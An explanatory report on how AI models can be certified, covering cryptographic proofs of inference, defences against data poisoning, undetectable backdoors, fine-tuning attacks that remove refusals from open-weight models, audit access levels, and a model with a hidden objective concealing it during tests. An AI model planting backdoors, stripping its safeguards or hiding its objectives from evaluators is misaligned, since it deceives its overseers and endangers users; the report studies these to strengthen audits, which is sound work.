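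### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the lender doesn't need to trust a chip maker. The software company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a short string that a public function computes from the weights and a secret random number. A secure commitment is hiding, meaning the string reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning the company can't later claim that the string stood for other weights. An ordinary hash hides the weights less well. If the model were a scorecard with five rules, a competitor could hash every plausible scorecard until one matched. The random number prevents this.

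The certifier puts the commitment in the certificate. For each application, the company sends the lender a score and a proof of the statement "I know weights that match this commitment, and with them the network gives this application a score of 0.07". A zero-knowledge proof shows the lender that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about the weights.

To make such a proof, software rewrites the network as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. It handles steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with 0, by looking up the results in a fixed table. It then encodes all the intermediate results as polynomials and commits to these polynomials too. The lender's software checks the polynomials at a few random points. A false calculation would almost certainly fail this check, because two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points.

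*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for audits of this kind. In its example, a financial institution has to convince an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model, without revealing the model.

They timed the proofs on a desktop computer. For a network with 7,800 parameters, trained on German credit data, each 21-kilobyte proof took 0.74 seconds to generate and 0.15 seconds to check. Generating the proof took about 110,000 times as long as running the network, which takes 6.7 microseconds. Proofs for image networks with between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds, because the software padded their calculations to the same size. Even if each credit-scoring proof took 7.8 seconds, one such computer could prove all 200,000 of a lender's yearly decisions in 18 days, so a lender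 could reasonably ask for a proof with every score.

An auditor would need to ask for a proof of every score. Otherwise, the company could use the certified model when the auditor requests one and a different model for customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and recommend closing it with hardware attestation or a log of all the service's outputs.

The proof also applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers. The rounding can change results by up to 0.1%, so a score of 0.05 could be off by 0.00005. That affects only applicants almost exactly at the cut-off, but the simplest solution is for the certifier to test the rounded version and the lender to use it.

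The lender still has to trust the mathematics behind the proof system and the software that checks the proofs. Some systems also need a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

### Proofs for large language models

Proofs for language models have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper also proposes a faster check that takes only 12 milliseconds on the lender's side. This check covers only one path of neurons through the network, and the proof reveals the weights on that path.

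Two faster systems came out in November 2026. Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that responses came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists possible uses, from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system for auditors of open-weight models.

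| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
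| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve used a fast commercial-style set-up on eight graphics processors as its baseline, while Solberg used Sable's own software. For Sable, a proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public prices, which an auditor can afford for spot checks but few providers would pay for every chat.

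The proofs also differ in how much of a model's output they check. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser criterion. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices between likely words and the decision to stop. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

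Both systems replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups its requests. Their proofs apply only to this replacement. The whole numbers wrap around at a limit, as hours do on a clock, where 8 hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. A dishonest provider could exploit this to pass off a wrong result as correct, so Solberg had to prove that no calculation in the network reaches Sable's limit of about 2.1 billion.

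The replacement usually behaves like the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Scores on whole tasks change less. For two other models, Sable's versions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. A certifier that tested the original would still have to repeat its tests on the whole-number version, and the provider would have to serve that version to customers.

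Song regards this as the main flaw of such systems, since providers want to keep serving their original models. Song's alternative checks random samples of the original computation and allows for rounding errors. However, at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work per proof. For a certificate, an exact proof about a slightly different model is probably better, provided the certifier has tested that model.

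Software errors are another risk. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

### The right model can still be a bad model

All four mechanisms work just as well for a bad model as for a good one. If version 4.2 refuses far more women than men, its signature is still valid, the chip still attests to it, and the proofs still pass. The same is true if someone made a harmful change to the weights before the certifier recorded the hash.

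Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can also show that someone calculated a test result correctly. An auditor might learn that the committed model got 92% of 10,000 loans right, without seeing the weights. But that result covers only those 10,000 loans. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could pass certification with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and then score under 30% on fresh data.

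In their remedy, the provider first commits to the model, which fixes it. The auditor draws the test data only after this commitment, and the data must be independent of both the model and its training data. The provider then proves how well the committed model did on them. Luck and colleagues prove that, under this procedure, a model that passes also has the certified property in the population the data came from, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate.

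Statisticians already insist on testing models with fresh cases, but they usually have to trust the provider that the model was finished first. A dated public commitment to the model lets anyone check this. The auditor also can't reuse test data once the provider has learned much about them, so each new version of the model needs a new set. The Attestable Audits prototype used public benchmarks, which were adequate for measuring costs. However, a provider could have trained its model on them, and running the audit in an enclave would not have revealed this.

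### Signatures that have to last

Under the AI Act, a provider must keep its declaration of conformity for ten years, and a refused applicant might go to court long after the company has replaced the model. The signature on the old weights has to remain convincing throughout. If someone breaks the signature algorithm in 2030, they could sign altered weights and date the signature 2026. The genuine signature would lose its value too, because nobody could tell it from a forgery.

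Most digital signatures in use rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both with Shor's algorithm. In August 2024, NIST published two standards for post-quantum signatures, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205. These signatures are meant to withstand attacks by such computers.

To protect an old certificate without repeating its tests, a certifier can sign the same manifest again with a post-quantum algorithm while the first signature is still trustworthy, and put the new signature in a dated public log. This works as long as the hashes in the manifest remain secure, and cryptographers generally expect hash functions to resist quantum computers better than most current signature algorithms. The compliance officer could ask which signature algorithm the software company uses and when it plans to switch to a post-quantum one.

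Zero-knowledge proofs raise the same question. The proof system that Scaramuzza and colleagues chose for their credit-scoring example would not be safe against a large quantum computer. They accepted this because an audit stays relevant for five to ten years, and they expected such computers to take longer than that to arrive. Their estimate doesn't allow for mathematical weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions instead. A bank that has to archive its proofs for a decade would be safer with such a system, even though the proofs are larger and take longer to check.

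## Certifying that a model withstands tampering

A signature makes the credit-scoring model tamper-evident, but the software company advertises the model as tamper-resistant, meaning that a harmful change is hard to make or has little effect. The evidence for tamper resistance is much weaker.

Attackers can tamper with a model at three stages. They can corrupt the training data, for instance by adding false loan records. If they train the model or work for the company that does, they can change its weights before release. If they get hold of a copy, they can change the weights after release. A defence at one stage may be useless at another. For example, checking loan records carefully won't stop an employee from editing the weights. Attackers can also alter the inputs to an unchanged model, but proofs of robustness deal with that separately.

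### Naming the attacker

No safe withstands every burglar. American safes therefore carry ratings such as TL-30, which means that testers with specified tools failed to break in within 30 minutes of work. A claim that a model resists tampering needs similar limits, and four things matter most:

- **Access:** can the attacker only submit loan records, or also read and change the weights?
- **Data:** what material does the attacker have for further training?
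- **Computing budget:** how much training can the attacker afford?
- **Goal:** does the attacker want one loan approved, or thousands of wrong decisions?

Without such limits, no model is tamper-resistant, because anyone with full access to the weights can replace them all with those of another model.

### What Article 15 and prEN 18282 require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning (manipulated training data), model poisoning (manipulated pre-trained components), inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article sets no minimum number of false records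 or amount of computing power that a system must withstand.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also leaves gaps. The software company isn't a third party to its own model, so the provision doesn't obviously cover a backdoor that the company plants. It also doesn't fit people who download an openly released model and change it with the developer's permission.

The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. It is meant to support this part of Article 15 and follows the same list of threats. Its chapter on testing covers confidentiality, resistance to poisoning and adversarial attacks, and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on what to assume about the attacker's knowledge.

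The draft promises objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but it acknowledges in its principles that nobody can eliminate every risk, and it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. For credit scoring, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, so it would be the first to assess its own justification.

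The draft standard prEN 18282 does not cover conventional cybersecurity, which is the main defence against an intruder who steals a password and replaces the weights on the server. A claim of conformity would therefore cover only some ways to tamper with the lender's system, and the compliance officer would still need the test reports to learn which attackers the model withstood.

### Voting against poisoned data

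Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, present a defence against poisoned data that comes with a proof. They divide the training data into separate groups, train one model on each and let the models vote. Suppose the software company has 400,000 past loans. It could sort them into 250 groups of about 1,600 and train a small model on each group, which would then vote to accept or refuse an applicant.

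A fixed calculation on each record determines its group, so adding a record can't move any others to a different group. The company also has to sort the records and use the same random numbers each time it trains, so that an unaltered group always produces the same model.

Adding or removing one loan changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose an applicant gets 170 votes to accept and 80 to refuse. Each vote the attacker flips reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 44 flipped votes, the result is 126 to 124, and the lender still accepts. After 45, it is 125 to 125, and the rule for ties decides. If ties go against the current winner, the number of additions or removals that can't change the result is

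⌊(winner's votes − other votes − 1) / 2⌋ = ⌊89 / 2⌋ = 44.

The brackets mean rounding down. Rewriting an existing record counts as one removal and one addition, because the new version may land in another group. The same vote therefore guarantees protection against only 22 rewritten records.

The theorem is useful even if someone poisoned the data before the certifier received them, because it applies from poisoned data to clean data as well as the reverse. If the received data give a vote of 170 to 80, any clean dataset that differs from them by at most 44 additions or removals would have given the same decision.

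Each applicant has a separate guarantee. When the vote is 130 to 120, the guarantee covers the addition or removal of at most four records, so an attacker can concentrate on close cases. The guarantee also does not establish that the decision is right. Most importantly, someone has to show that the attacker could not have changed more than 44 records. If one loan broker supplied 2% of the data, or 8,000 records, this guarantee does not protect against a dishonest broker.

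### What the votes cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three collections of small images. The last column below gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and provably protected.

| Images | Training examples | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
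| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the loss of accuracy is large, and nine changes are only 0.018% of the training data. Using more models can reduce both the accuracy and the number of changes tolerated. With 250 models, each learns from about 200 photographs and gets only 35% of test images right, so the vote is seldom won by a wide margin. Loan records with a few dozen inputs may be easier to learn from than photographs, but the company would have to test that.

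The results are much better against a weaker attacker who can change only the labels. Each model can then safely learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided into groups, one for each model. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. In the lender's case, such an attacker could falsify whether past borrowers repaid but couldn't change their applications. Writing "withstands 392 alterations" on a certificate without describing the attacker would be badly misleading.

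*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method's guarantees by using each example in several models, following a particular pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both the original method and this version are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if a conjecture holds and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. If so, large improvements must come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

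The software company sells a single network, so it would have to rebuild its product to use this guarantee. That seems feasible for credit scoring, but the developer of a large language model would have to train many models, each on a small fraction of its text, and run them all for every answer. This would be very expensive, and the answers would probably be much less accurate.

### Backdoors that tests can't find

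A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors if the attacker can plant them only by poisoning the training data. But it doesn't help if the attacker trains the models.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan model. The dishonest supplier sells customers advice on how to change a few digits of their requested loan amount so that the model approves them. The bank's random test cases would almost never include the right change.

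"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in some simple networks that are undetectable by any efficient test, even one with access to the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems or the "planted clique" problem are as hard as cryptographers believe. In these constructions, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

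The theorem covers two types of network with one hidden layer, so it doesn't show that every backdoor in every model is undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by fixed random numbers and compresses it, and whose later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences. In these networks, honest and tampered weights are statistically so similar that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The trainer can alter any input while leaving the output almost unchanged, but nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of original and altered inputs. The restrictions on the network are substantial, but a certifier can't assume that deeper networks are safe.

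Backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data are easier to counter. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the trigger rule, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The training procedure learned the rule from that many examples, so the defender can learn it by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers and defenders both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

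Certifiers have difficulty getting the examples. A defender might collect them after an incident, but a certifier examining a new model usually has none and may not know whether it contains a backdoor.

The certifier can instead control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer used them and followed the agreed algorithm. Such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also depends on a standard algorithm, so it suits a customer that only rents computing power. A lender that pays the software company to decide how to train the model has no agreed algorithm to check.

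### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

The idea comes from older work on unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around at a limit and gets 15% of sums wrong, scattered at random. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u and y − u. The user then uses it to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, it is almost certainly right, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

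A similar method works for a model if the true answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose risk depends only on income, and an applicant earns €50,000. The lender runs the model on incomes of €30,000 and €40,000 and gets risks of 0.10 and 0.08. Extending the line to €50,000 gives a risk of 0.06. The lender never enters the applicant's own figures into the model, so a trigger hidden in them has no effect. If risk depends on several inputs, the lender picks two random points on a line with the application, repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates.

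This method requires no trust in the trainer. The lender only needs to check, on random cases, that the model is accurate on average. But small errors grow when the lender extends the line. In the basic version of the theorem, a model with 30 inputs must be accurate to within 0.0001 on most cases to guarantee a result within 0.06.

The method also requires the true relationship to be simple. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have versions for relationships close to a linear function, a polynomial or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. If the risk of default were that close to linear, the lender could fit its own scorecard to 10,000 past loans and wouldn't need the network. The approach is more promising where customers have few labelled examples, but nobody has shown that it works for a chatbot.

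Randomised smoothing and further training, two familiar remedies, are unreliable against a malicious trainer. Randomised smoothing adds noise to copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer, so it can fail if the trainer has corrupted the answers throughout the region the noise reaches. Some backdoors survive further training, as the 2022 paper showed.

### Tampering with released weights

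Developers of open-weight language models publish the weights for anyone to download. They usually train the models to refuse harmful requests, and a certifier might want to know whether the models still refuse them after further training.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. In the researchers' own tests, TAR was the first method to resist tampering. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two teams who later found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

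This seems to be a common pattern. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (updates of the model's weights). When other teams attack, even the best defences last only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They excluded attacks that reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker.

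At least one kind of tampering pushed every model above 0.74. The published TAR model reached about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without the defence. But before any tampering, TAR had already reduced the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, partly because some answers were in the wrong format. When the researchers applied TAR to three models themselves, the average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and didn't improve on the other two.

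The results depended heavily on the attacker's budget. Against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and to data of which only 2% was harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two tuned defences got any model's score below 0.82. A provider could truthfully advertise the first result, and a buyer who didn't ask about the budget would think the model was safe.

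Tampering can also be accidental. Fine-tuning on harmless data has made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A lender that adapts an open-weight chatbot to answer borrowers' questions could weaken the chatbot's safeguards without meaning to.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model trained to refuse may still have dangerous knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring it by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation and caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

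The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with fairly harmless questions about weapons-related biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier defences. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid another defence that was applied after training.

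This is the strongest published result in these sources on released weights, but the attackers' budget was small. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good training material, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Researchers haven't measured how the quality of such material affects the result, so nobody knows how much this would hinder a determined attacker.

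Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a document, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with such documents. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn without any particular set of facts. The experiments covered one subject and fairly small models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that filtering would work as well in a frontier model.

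### The strongest honest wording

If the software company rebuilt its credit-scoring model as a vote and let the certifier check the training, a certificate could read as follows. The figures are invented.

> Version 5.0 decides by a majority vote of 250 models, identified by the attached hashes. For 6,200 of 10,000 randomly drawn applications, adding or removing any 44 loans in the training set of 400,000 cannot change the decision. The certifier supplied the random numbers for training and verified a proof that the provider followed the published algorithm. This certificate does not cover larger changes to the training data or any change to the released weights. Lenders can detect changed weights by checking the signature.

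The guarantee about the 44 loans has been proved, so it holds against any attacker who stays within that limit. Verifying the training rules out tampering with the random numbers, but it doesn't show that the published algorithm is good. For the released weights, the certificate covers only the detection of tampering, because a lender's employee with full access could still replace the models.

An open-weight language model would need a different certificate, again with invented figures:

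> A named laboratory had full access to the weights identified below. It trained the model further in four runs, each with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens from the listed dataset. The highest score on the listed biology test was 29%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The testers supplied no reference documents. The result does not cover larger budgets, other training material, other methods or other kinds of harm.

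Like a safe's rating, this text records that testers tried to defeat the protection within a set budget and failed. If they later succeeded with a larger budget, the certificate should state that budget but not the method. A buyer could then compare that budget with a likely attacker's.

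## What certifiers may inspect and who pays them

Testers can attack an open-weight model without asking its developer, but most commercial models are closed, so a certifier sees only what the developer agrees to show. The software company behind the credit-scoring model could let a certifier only send applications to its server, or it could hand over the model itself and all its training records. The company would normally choose and pay the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason not to inspect the model too closely.

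### Four levels of access

Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the certifier can do with the credit-scoring model | Conclusions it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit applications and read the scores | The error rate on independent cases, and the existence of any fault found | Which version ran, and how it treats inputs nobody tried |
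| Documents | Read test reports, training records and minutes | Whether the company followed its procedures, if its records are true | Whether the records are true |
| Partial internals | Read some of the network's internal numbers and samples of its logs | Whether those records match the certifier's own measurements | Anything outside the samples |
| Full weights | Hash, analyse and retrain the network | Which model the certifier examined, whether it has a proved property, and how much retraining it withstands | Backdoors that no efficient test can find |

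All the sampling tests need only the model's outputs. Randomised smoothing also needs only outputs, but most other proofs need the weights, as does any test of resistance to fine-tuning.

A certifier with access to a model's weights still needs documents. The weights alone might let it prove that a higher income never raises the estimated risk, but they wouldn't show whether the company tests each new version before release.

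For language models, a certifier also needs to know which part of the system it is testing. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, either the model or a separate filter may have blocked it, and an outside tester can't tell which. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to find out how much harm the system could do if the safeguards failed.

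### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. The levels combine access with time, interviews and monitoring. An auditor looks at the whole company, because the company may use models internally that it never sells. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate, insure or certify AI and could gain business from the proposal.

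| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main access | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs of several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
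| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial internals, log samples, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full weights of all models; any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
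| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 look for mistakes and carelessness and assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, while auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also look for deception.

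Suppose a developer runs a safety test ten times and reports only the three best results. An AAL-1 auditor would probably see only those three, while an AAL-2 auditor who reran the test and read a sample of logs might notice the other seven. If the developer also secretly trained a second model, an AAL-3 auditor could find it by comparing the company's total computer use with the training runs it declared.

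In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The levels would make certificates easier to read. One of the paper's examples of an AAL-1 conclusion is that auditors with API access found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader can see from this how long the auditors looked and what access they had.

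### What laws assume and what evaluators can see

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments with the access that outside evaluators have. Seventeen date from after 2019 and come from at least 13 jurisdictions. The other four are for comparison and include the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill.

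For each instrument, they estimated how much access its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, using a five-level scale whose first four levels match those above. They then compared each estimate with the highest level of access that the UK's AI Security Institute and three private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, leaving out one-off arrangements.

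An instrument is green if evaluators have enough access. It is amber if they don't but a secure access arrangement could in principle close the gap, and red if they would need access that nobody provides at scale. Seth and Sankarapu discuss seven cases in detail:

| Instrument | Rating |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Red |
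| Singapore's AI Verify and its framework for generative AI | Green and amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Amber |
| India's AI governance guidelines | Amber |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Amber |
| OECD recommendation | Amber |

Seth and Sankarapu report that their overall result holds under plausible changes to the contested ratings. But some of the published ratings don't seem to follow from the rule. Seth and Sankarapu say the Council of Europe convention and the OECD recommendation assume only behavioural evidence, which evaluators can already access, so both should be green. Article 55 and SB 53 have identical entries for access, but one is amber and the other red. The colours seem to reflect how hard it would be to verify the strongest safety claims associated with each instrument, rather than what evidence the instrument accepts.

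Singapore's AI Verify, for example, is rated green for measurable claims, such as those about bias, and amber because it can't rule out hidden objectives or deception. But the regulator doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe, so the amber rating concerns a claim that AI Verify doesn't make. The comparison is more useful for warning people who read certificates than for ranking laws.

### Whether tests can rule out a hidden objective

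The paper's main argument doesn't depend on the colours. Suppose one language model has a hidden objective and conceals it whenever it is tested, and another has no such objective. Both produce the same test results, so no evaluator could use those results alone to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural evidence can't verify that a model has no hidden objective, however good the tests are.

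This is correct if "verify" means "prove", but test results can still be evidence. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective. Models without one always pass the test, and models with one pass 30% of the time because they sometimes give themselves away. After a pass, the probability of a hidden objective falls to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 3.2%.

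If models with a hidden objective always passed, a pass would leave the probability of a hidden objective at 10%. Seth and Sankarapu have this case in mind. The real pass rate for such models is somewhere between 0 and 100%, and nobody knows it for a new model. Evaluators can estimate it only roughly, for instance by counting how many planted objectives their tests catch.

A similar objection applies to looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in one set of experiments, but a model with a concealed objective that the probes miss gets the same result as a model without one. Full access allows a more thorough search, but finding nothing still doesn't prove that the model has no concealed objective.

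Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is too immature to close the gap on its own, and that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or errors. They propose that laws limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and that developers let evaluators use probes and compare models before and after training. Both work at Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that could benefit if evidence from these methods became standard.

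### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Access helps only if the certifier wants to find faults. The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the regulator.

An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants and auditors told researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200–300, often less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors had therefore presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

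Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
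- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

Near the end, the agency also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. There, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less common.

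Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors. The new system also lowered plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audit, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

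For AI in particular, it matters whether a second auditor can repeat the first one's measurement. An agency can measure the same chimney again, and a second laboratory could repeat an accuracy test. If one laboratory finds that the credit-scoring model gets 8% of 10,000 random loans wrong, another that draws 10,000 more from the same records should get a similar result. A difference of more than about 0.75 percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But a second auditor has no comparable measurement to repeat when the first reports that a company has a "sound safety culture" or that a model has no hidden objective.

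### Seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from private certifiers to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the holders of two seals with about half a million popular sites. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for mailing lists, installed downloads on test computers and recorded spam and spyware. Edelman served on the company's advisory board.

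Of 924 sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms.

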